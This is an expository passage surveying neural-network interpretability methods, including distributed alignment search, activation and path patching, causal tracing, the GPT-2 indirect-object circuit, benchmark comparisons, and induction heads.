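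Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that reads two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. The answer is "true" for "A, A, B, B", where both pairs match, and "false" for "A, B, C, C", where only one does. With learned subspaces, the network behaved like an algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results, with an interchange accuracy of up to 100%. A brute-force search for the best way to assign the algorithm's variables to whole neurons reached only 60%, where chance is 50%.

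They then returned to BERT and MoNLI. They reached 100% using two 256-dimensional subspaces of a single activation in layer 9, one for the relation between the nouns and one for negation. In 2020, the swaps had worked only within small groups of examples. But the 2023 figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same data that DAS was trained on. They show that a suitable subspace exists for those examples, but not how well it would work on others.

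The researchers also checked what the subspaces contain. They could split BERT's subspace for the relation into one part that stores the first noun and another that stores the second, with an interchange accuracy of 97–98%. Copying both nouns from another example also copies the relation between them, so BERT's perfect score had not shown that it computes the relation at that point. The small network had also scored perfectly, but the same attempt to split "equal" into its objects scored about 51%, so that network seems to store equality itself.

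Another check applied DAS to networks with random weights. It couldn't raise accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues take this as reassurance that DAS doesn't create behaviour from nothing. The result is also a reason for caution, because a large activation gives the search many directions to choose from, and some may produce the desired output by accident.

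### Can a learned subspace mislead?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that it can, and gave a very small example. A network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The output always equals x. The first hidden value varies but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

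Suppose we run the network on x = 1 but replace the component of its hidden values along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from a run on x = 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, so the swap is a complete success by the usual standard, even though it left h₃ unchanged. The difference in h₁ between the two runs made h₂ nonzero, which no real input does. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

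Makelov and colleagues expected the illusion to be common in the feed-forward blocks of transformers. In the smallest GPT-2, each block's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. The researchers looked for the illusion in sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", where GPT-2 should predict "Mary". An earlier study had traced how the model passes on which name came first, and found no significant role for the feed-forward block in layer 8. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this information in that block, and another in the residual stream after the same layer.

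| Copied from a sentence with the names in the other order | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name. In the feed-forward block, copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, while copying only one direction removed almost half of the preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore. The small example showed the same pattern. The researchers judged the residual stream direction genuine, based on further tests of how the model uses it.

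In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to both the test and the evidence. Everyone agrees that h₃ is the correct answer in the small network, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a part that the output weights ignore. Removing that part and copying the rest from x = 5 to x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction too. Wu and colleagues argue that activations in real networks naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so finding such a part reflects the network's geometry and is not an illusion.

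They also considered the GPT-2 result too weak to interpret. In their view, if the direction flips only 4.2% of predictions, the search has failed to find the variable. They cite interchange accuracies of around 85% in their own work on Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that accuracy is too strict a measure here, because several components may share a signal. For example, three components that each remove half of the preference would together flip the answer.

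Wu and colleagues are right that the test can reject a correct direction, but their reply is less convincing on the comparison in the table. If the feed-forward block passes on the order of the names, replacing its whole activation should have at least some of the effect of replacing one direction in it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, in which the block contains two signals that normally cancel out and DAS copies only one of them. They consider it implausible that so many blocks would contain such pairs. Under either explanation, the block as a whole does not change the answer in a normal run.

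Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raised a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The definition of causal abstraction allows any translation between activations and variables, whereas DAS allows only rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted translations can match any network to any algorithm, so a perfect score would carry no information. As in Pimentel and colleagues' result for probes, a powerful enough method always succeeds.

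Results from DAS still have meaning, because a rotation can fail, and often does. But they depend on the assumption that networks store variables in linear subspaces, which causal abstraction itself gives no reason to believe. Without this assumption, there is no agreed way to decide how complex a translation may be.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Both DAS directions in the GPT-2 experiment, including the one Makelov and colleagues considered genuine, had a larger effect than the whole activation that contained them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found this pattern throughout the published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. The benchmark's creators had taken these high scores as a sign that DAS finds the features with the most causal effect.

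Tanyel and Ayvaz explain the excess with a short calculation. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, copying the whole activation changes the output by w · Δ. If one splits Δ into two perpendicular parts, Δ₁ + Δ₂, then

w · Δ = w · Δ₁ + w · Δ₂

So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction. If the whole has an effect of 1 and DAS finds a part with an effect of 3, the remainder must have an effect of −2. If the effects in Makelov's feed-forward block added up exactly, the remainder would contribute about −55%. DAS may find a larger effect because it has left out whatever opposes the change, so a larger effect does not mean that it has isolated the variable more cleanly.

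The usual training objective encourages this because DAS normally minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired output becomes more probable, so training always favours a stronger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced it with an objective that penalises any difference from the effect of changing the whole input. They tested this on the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly that effect. Across fourteen models, the learned effect dropped from far above this value to close to it. Inside the networks, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at most of the places they tested, including some where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

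This settles part of the earlier dispute. Makelov and colleagues were right that a successful swap can overstate what a network does at a given place, but opposing parts of an active pathway can cause this without a dormant one. There is also evidence that swaps can produce unnatural activations, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. To check for overstatement, a researcher can copy the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training, and compare the effect with that of the swap.

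Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the problem because it measures only whether the answer flips. If copying the whole activation already flips an answer, a learned direction with three times the effect gets the same score. The 100% results from 2023 are therefore compatible with effects much larger than copying the whole activation would produce, and checking this would require the sizes of the effects.

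## How did these tests become activation patching?

Researchers still use the operation that Vig and colleagues used in 2020, in which they run a model on one text, overwrite a component with its value from another text, and measure how the output changes. Since 2022 they have tried other ways to produce the second run, reversed the direction of copying, adopted a different measure of the output, and narrowed the target from a whole component to one connection between two components. They also gave the operation a new name, which led to a dispute over credit.

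### A patch measures an indirect effect

Suppose a model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find which parts of the model contribute to this answer, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) pairs the prompt with a second one, "The Louvre is in". The researcher copies an activation from the Louvre run, such as the output of one feed-forward block at the landmark's name, into the Colosseum run. If "Paris" becomes more likely, the block carries information about which landmark the text names.

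For a component z and a measure m of the output, such as the probability of "Paris", the effect of the patch is

m(Colosseum, with z = z_Louvre) − m(Colosseum)

Vig and colleagues calculated a neuron's indirect effect from the same kind of run, with "nurse" in place of "Colosseum" and "man" in place of "Louvre". The only difference is that they divided the change by the baseline value. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats activation patching as the exact way to compute an indirect effect and follows Vig's procedure.

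The choice of second text determines which parts of the model the experiment can find. Patching from the Louvre text locates parts that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate parts that record the language, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate parts that select which fact to recall. Patching cannot reveal parts that respond only to what the two texts share.

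### Causal tracing and the location of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the operation to ask where a language model stores facts. Researchers often call this paper ROME, after the editing method it introduced. Instead of writing a second text, Meng and colleagues damaged the first one with random noise. For each fact, they ran the model in three ways:

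1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong. The noise is three times as large as the normal variation in the embeddings.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one activation to its clean value.

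They called this procedure causal tracing. If P is the probability of the correct answer, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 40%, that activation would have an indirect effect of 39.9 points, out of a total effect of 92.2 points.

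Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The total effect was 18.6 points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered the most at layer 15, 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward blocks had an effect of up to 6.6 points and attention blocks only 1.6. Effects were also strong in the last layers at the end of the text. The researchers expected this, since the model makes its prediction there and the restored activation includes the results of all the earlier clean computation.

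They also checked whether the early effect depends on the feed-forward blocks. They restored the residual stream at the subject's last token but held that token's feed-forward blocks at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers had about the same effect as before. Holding the attention blocks fixed did not produce this pattern. They concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks look up properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers later copies the result to the end of the text.

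To test this, they adapted a technique from research on image generators and changed the weights of one middle feed-forward block so that the model would link a subject to a new fact. On a standard set of facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### Tracing does not show where to edit

If causal tracing finds where the model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, produced correctly. They edited each fact at nine layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer.

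The tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer to edit alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing layer 6 changed those facts too.

Part of this result could be a ceiling effect. Hase and colleagues found that ROME achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points even though much of the variation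 was still unexplained. Tracing helped most when the editing task copied causal tracing by adding noise to the subject and training the model to answer correctly anyway.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar, but only about the middle layers. The finding doesn't affect the tracing measurements, which describe where information about the subject passes during a run. But it undermines using an edit to confirm those measurements, because the edit would probably have succeeded at other layers too.

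### Noise, direction and the logit difference

Later researchers mostly stopped using noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that noise sometimes fails to corrupt the answer. They cite a 2023 study by Zhang and Nanda in which the model could still recover the right answer when the noise was only slightly weaker than in ROME. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, had found their results robust to different noise settings. Using a second text instead of noise also gives the researcher more control. "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" are both completed by a country, so patching between them isolates the parts of the model that distinguish the two people.

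Researchers can also copy activations in either direction. Causal tracing copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising shows whether a component is enough to restore the answer, and noising shows whether the component is necessary for that answer. The two methods can give different results for the same component.

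They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds when both words are present. If both words are replaced with random ones, restoring the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. But corrupting the head in a clean run destroys the answer, so denoising would miss a head that the model needs. If two heads are redundant, only denoising finds them, because corrupting one leaves the other working.

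The measure of the output matters as well. Adding 2 to a word's logit raises its probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, or from 30% to about 76%, so a component that always makes the same contribution can look trivial in one sentence and decisive in another. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the correct and the incorrect answer. This measure is closely related to Vig's ratio, because

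log [ p(he) / p(she) ] = logit(he) − logit(she)

Taking the logarithm removes the problem with adding up effects on a ratio. If ten neurons each double the ratio, each adds 0.69 to the logit difference, for a total of 6.9.

The logit difference can still mislead in denoising experiments. A corrupted run often gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial repair. Looking at the two logits separately can reveal this.

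### From components to paths

Patching a component also changes the later components that depend on it, so the result does not show whether the component affects the output directly or through them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate the two cases, and used it to trace how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The study became the best-known circuit analysis of a language model.

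Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. That difference makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". To make the second text, the researchers replaced the names in the sentence with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the text no longer indicates who should receive the drink. They used only single-token names, which keeps every position in the two texts aligned.

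To measure the direct effect of head h on the output, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on both texts and save the activations.
2. Run it on the Mary text again, with h set to its value from the Alice text and every other head frozen at its value from the Mary text. Only the feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation respond to the change.
3. Save the final residual stream from this run.
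4. Run the Mary text once more, insert the saved residual stream, and measure the logit difference.

The other heads are frozen, so they cannot pass on the change in h. If the logit difference still falls, h must affect the output without going through another head. To test the path from h to a later head in the same way, the researchers save what the later head would receive as its query, key or value, insert only that in the last run, and let everything after it respond normally.

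Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found that three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 had the largest positive direct effects on it. At the end of the sentence, an average of 0.59 of these heads' attention goes to "Mary", and the heads copy the name they attend to. When the researchers passed names through the heads' output weights, the same name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

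They next looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries, and found four in layers 7 and 8. These four heads attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name. They depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Some of those earlier heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and others attend from the second "John" to the word just after the first. The full circuit has 26 heads and amounts to a simple algorithm that finds all the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the other.

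What do the four heads in the middle transmit? It could be the repeated name itself or the position where it first occurred. The researchers patched the heads' outputs from sentences that changed one of these and kept the other. The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if the signal is original and −1 if it is reversed, and the name is 0 if it is random. Reversing only the position should give −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. Reversing both should give −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. Like the interchange interventions of Geiger, Richardson and Potts, this tests what an activation represents, and it shows that these heads mostly pass on a position.

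### How complete is the circuit?

To evaluate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference changed by 0.46, or 13%, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. When they disabled all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit. Some other heads reduce the logit difference, so leaving them out can make an incomplete circuit look better. A simpler circuit, without either group of heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference.

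They therefore also compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The two stayed close for random groups of heads, but a search for the worst case found groups that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model can evidently solve the task in ways the circuit does not include. The analysis also leaves the feed-forward blocks unexplained, although the model fails without those after the first layer.

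The circuit did help predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" added in the middle of the text, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John, which should make the task easier, lowered the error rate to 0.4%.

### Faster searches

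Path patching takes many runs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 28,512 possible connections from one head to the query, key or value of a head in a later layer. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues published a method that automates the search by scoring the connections and keeping those whose effect exceeds a threshold.

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023 and Syed and colleagues studied further, avoids the separate runs by estimating the effects from a gradient:

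effect of patching z ≈ (z_other − z) · ∂m/∂z

Here z_other is the component's value on the second text. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide the numbers needed for every component. In 2019, Michel and colleagues scored the importance of attention heads using the same approximation with z_other set to zero, then took the absolute value.

The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly between the two values. A common improvement, "integrated gradients", averages the gradient at several points between them. Mueller and colleagues used five points in their benchmark.

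### Who gets the credit?

The early papers on patching credit the NLP work they borrow from. Meng and colleagues describe causal tracing as an application of causal mediation analysis and cite both Pearl and Vig. Yonatan Belinkov was a co-author of both Meng's paper and Vig's. Wang and colleagues write that path patching generalises the method that Vig and colleagues brought to language models.

The technique's origin became harder to see after ROME. Hase and colleagues took causal tracing from ROME and credit ROME for it, which is accurate for the version with noise. But a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda credited ROME with activation patching in general. Saphra and Wiegreffe correct this in a footnote, naming Vig and colleagues (2020) and Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) as the first to apply the technique to neural networks. They also point out that the guide counted activation patching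 as mechanistic interpretability but did not count the ROME paper, even though the paper uses the technique.

Nanda's later guide with Heimersheim is more complete. It lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching, and cites both 2020 papers among many earlier uses, without saying which came first. It also cites a 2019 paper by Soulos and colleagues, so even the corrected date depends on how similar a method must be to count as activation patching. Mueller and colleagues use the names more carefully. They use "activation patching" broadly, to include replacing activations with zeros or noise, and reserve "interchange intervention" for replacing them with values from another input.

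People and language models still misattribute this research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 credits the indirect-object circuit to Anthropic, but it was the work of researchers at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

### Testing patching against its alternatives

By 2025 there were many ways to find a circuit, and each new paper tended to evaluate its method differently. Mueller and colleagues built *MIB* to compare them on the same tasks, including indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. It patches everything outside a proposed circuit with activations from a second text and calculates

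faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component is patched. Suppose the model prefers the correct answer by 4, the fully patched model prefers the other answer by 4, and the circuit alone preserves a preference of 2. Its faithfulness is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of different sizes and measures the average distance from 1, so lower scores are better.

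The table gives these distances for the indirect-object task. The last column is for a small network that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. That column's scores measure how well each method ranks true connections above false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| How the method scores connections | GPT-2 small (distance) | Qwen2.5 0.5B (distance) | Known circuit (ranking) |
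|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Gradient estimate, with average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

Surprisingly, exact patching did worse than its approximations on Qwen and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had to run it on fewer examples. A more basic limitation is that exact patching measures each connection while all the others work normally, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands of connections together. The gradient methods have the same limitation, so it can't fully explain why exact patching did worse.

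For the plain gradient estimate, values from a second text worked much better than average activations in GPT-2 (0.03 against 0.29, where lower is better), but only slightly better in Qwen (0.15 against 0.18). The benchmark also favours second texts, because it evaluates circuits by patching from one. Averages did slightly better on the known circuit, where the correct answer does not depend on patching.

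The other part of *MIB* tests methods for finding a variable inside an activation. In one task, a method has to change the continent that a model associates with a city without changing the country or language. In Gemma 2 2B, the learned subspaces of distributed alignment search (DAS) succeeded 75% of the time on average across layers. Selected neurons reached 66%, selected sparse autoencoder features 64%, and copying the whole activation 48%. Copying the whole activation does badly because it also changes the other attributes. No method found good evidence that the models represent the carried 1 in two-digit addition as a single variable.

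BlackboxNLP, a workshop that NLP researchers founded in 2018, used the benchmark for a public competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes entries from three teams on circuits and one on variables. One circuit team averaged the scores of several methods. Another resampled the training data and dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign. Both matched or beat the strongest earlier methods on most of the tests they entered, but neither won overall, because the ranking depends on whether it rewards circuits that perform well or circuits that behave like the full model. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its circuits were excellent for indirect objects in GPT-2, scoring 0.02 (lower is better), but poor for the same task in Qwen, scoring 0.57.

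The team working on variables added a nonlinear function to the training of DAS. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the score for a city's continent from 75% to 84%, but it did not help with carrying a 1. Arad and colleagues warn, as Sutter and colleagues had argued, that a flexible enough method can find variables the model does not contain. They want more controls before researchers treat such gains as discoveries about the model.

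Researchers still use the indirect-object task in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, partly because new results can be compared with the existing circuit. Patching has also reached people outside the field. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool in which users drag an activation from one text onto another. In its example, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the activation at "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Copying that activation into "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", presumably because the rest of the sentence makes a city a more likely answer than a country.

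A study with 61 non-experts could not establish whether they learned more from this tool than from an existing one. Lincroft and colleagues also oversimplify in the tool's explanation of patching, where they write that if the output does not change, the relevant information must be somewhere else. The activation may instead hold half of what the model needs, as the "Nobel Peace" example shows.

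## What did the circuits research on image models contribute?

The term "circuit", which Wang and colleagues used for what they traced in GPT-2, comes from research on image models. Most of the NLP methods described so far start from a property or a behaviour and look for the activations connected with it. Chris Olah's group at OpenAI started from the weights instead. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach and compared it to the discovery of cells with early microscopes.

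### Three claims about image networks

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative:

1. **Features.** The basic units of a network are features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations and often to single neurons.
2. **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can read meaningful algorithms from those weights.
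3. **Universality.** Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" acknowledges that others had already suggested something like its first claim, that features correspond to directions, and its third, that similar features and circuits form in different models. NLP researchers had treated directions as concepts since 2013, and in 2018 they ranked neurons in translation models by how well those neurons matched neurons in other networks. The second claim, that weights connect features to form circuits, was the most distinctive.

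### Reading a curve detector from its weights

Their main example is a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one of these neurons, its activity faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every place in the image. A 5 × 5 grid connects one simple curve detector to a more sophisticated one in a later layer. The later neuron receives

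input = Σ over the 25 squares of (weight × activity of the earlier detector at that square)

and adds similar inputs from other earlier neurons.

When both detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. Suppose five squares along an arc have weight 1 and the other twenty have weight −0.2. If the earlier detector is active at strength 1 on all five squares of the arc, the later neuron's input is 5. If it is equally active on five squares in a straight line that crosses the arc once, the input is 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2. The later neuron therefore detects a long curve when the earlier detector is active on short pieces of it in the right places.

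The other weights fit this interpretation. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve, so they suppress the later neuron. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one neuron in the family to the next.

As a further test, the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their account of the algorithm. The resulting neurons behaved much like the originals, so the algorithm is enough to produce most of the behaviour. It does not explain every weight, since the real neurons also have many small connections whose role the researchers do not understand.

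The weights of a second circuit show how InceptionV1 recognises dog heads. The network has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. These pathways inhibit each other over several layers before later neurons combine them. A probe for "dog head" could also succeed on a network that detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, so its score would not reveal which method the network used.

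The evidence for universality was much thinner, and Olah and colleagues call it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four image networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, but had not systematically compared the circuits behind them. In their third example circuit, the car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. Cammarata reinterpreted this in 2026.

Lakretz and colleagues published their LSTM circuit first, but by 2018 Olah had begun to study how weights implement neurons, and he presented the main ideas in a 2019 talk. The two groups worked at about the same time, so they probably reached the idea independently.

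### Rebuilding the approach for transformers

The weight between two neurons in an image network is the same for every photograph, but an attention head connects different words in each sentence. The head's output also goes into a residual stream, which any later layer can use and whose individual coordinates have no special meaning. Olah, by then at the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues therefore needed a different way to interpret weights.

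Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, began with very small models. Their transformers had at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, and the analysis also left out layer normalisation. They first separated the part of each head that controls where it looks from the part that controls what it copies. In the notation used earlier for attention, these are

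W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

W_OV = W_V W_O

They called the first matrix the "QK circuit" and the second the "OV circuit". The relevance score of position j for position i is x_i W_QK x_jᵀ (before scaling), and the head adds x_j W_OV to the stream in proportion to the attention weight. The four original matrices act only in these two pairs, so there is no need to interpret a query or a key by itself.

If one holds the attention weights fixed, the output of these simplified models is a linear function of the input tokens. One can then multiply out the layers and write the output as a sum of paths. For a model with one layer, the scores for the next token at position i are

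logits_i = x_i W_U + Σ_h Σ_j a_ij^h x_j W_OV^h W_U

where W_U is the unembedding matrix, h runs over the heads, and j runs over the positions up to i. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the output. It can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term is a path through one head.

In a one-layer model, x_j is just a token's embedding, so one can write each part of a head as a table over pairs of tokens. One table shows how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token, and the other shows how much each earlier token raises the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but one can search them for the largest values. Most heads in the one-layer models largely copied, raising the probability of tokens that had already appeared.

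In the tables, Elhage and colleagues also often found errors that follow directly from the separation between where a head looks and what it copies. Suppose a head learns to help predict the last word of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", even when other words come between "keep" and the rest of the phrase. At both "in" and "at", the head attends to "keep" to raise the score of the correct next word. But the effect of attending to "keep" depends only on "keep", so the head has to raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay" in both places. It therefore also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

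### How heads combine

With a second layer, heads can use the output of earlier heads. There are three ways to do so:

- In Q-composition, an earlier head changes the later head's query, which determines what it looks for.
- In K-composition, an earlier head changes the keys, which determine what each position offers as a match.
- In V-composition, an earlier head changes the values, so the later head passes on information that has already moved once.

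V-composition creates paths from input to output. If each of two layers has 12 heads, multiplying out the layers gives one direct path, 24 paths through a single head, and 12 × 12 = 144 paths through two heads. Each two-head path works like an additional "virtual" head that moves information in two steps.

The researchers measured how much the virtual heads mattered by recording every attention pattern in a normal run, then running the model again with those patterns fixed and the two-head paths removed. Removing these paths had only a small effect on the prediction loss. In the two-layer model, the important combination was K-composition, which changes where the later head attends.

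### An induction head, step by step

Suppose a text has token A at position 1, B at position 2, and A again at position 9. If the text is repeating itself, the next token should be B. A pair of attention heads can make this prediction.

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" at position 2 attends to position 1 and copies A. The residual stream at position 2 now contains both "this token is B" and "the token before it was A".
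2. In the second layer, the "induction head" at position 9 forms a query from the current token, A. The key at position 2 comes from the part of the stream that records the previous token, which is also A. The two match, so the head attends to position 2.
3. The head copies the token at position 2, which is B, and raises its score as the next token.

The part of the relevance score that produces this match is

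x_9 W_QK (x_1 W_OV^prev)ᵀ

where W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV^prev to the previous-token head. It is large when positions 1 and 9 hold the same token. A standard one-layer model cannot do this, because the key at position 2 would only contain information about B and its position.

The algorithm does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so it should also work on nonsense. Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row, and the induction heads attended to the right positions.

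Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. If a head copies, a group of tokens should raise its own scores. The table M from input tokens to output scores should then have positive eigenvalues, meaning that v M = λ v with λ > 0 for such a group v. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in the induction heads they were overwhelmingly positive, both for the table that copies tokens and for the one that matches them. Elhage and colleagues warn that this is strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens.

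They later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of which heads combine. In the corrected version, the previous-token head keeps the same role, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit was therefore somewhat larger than they had first described, even in this very small model.

When an induction head finds no earlier copy of the current token, it attends to the first token in the text and adds very little. This is the "no-op" behavior that Clark and colleagues had described, observed here two years before Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks. To avoid misreading such cases, Elhage and colleagues weighted attention by the size of the vector that the head copies, and credited Kobayashi and colleagues with introducing this approach.

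### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the study to 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It examined in-context learning, which here means predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The researchers measured it by subtracting the average loss at the 500th token from the average loss at the 50th.

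Early in training, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, a difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The jump happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in models of very different sizes, and induction heads formed in the same period. The one-layer models showed no such jump and formed no induction heads.

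Individual predictions changed as one would expect. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. It got worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen at the same time need not cause each other, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key before it:

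new k_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. This gives a head the information about the previous token that it would otherwise need another head to provide. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now have it too, and they did. In models with two or more layers, the jump came earlier than before.

The strongest evidence comes from removing induction heads. In small models without feed-forward blocks, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with feed-forward blocks, it also reduced in-context learning considerably, but the heads' own contribution is harder to measure because feed-forward blocks can interact with the heads.

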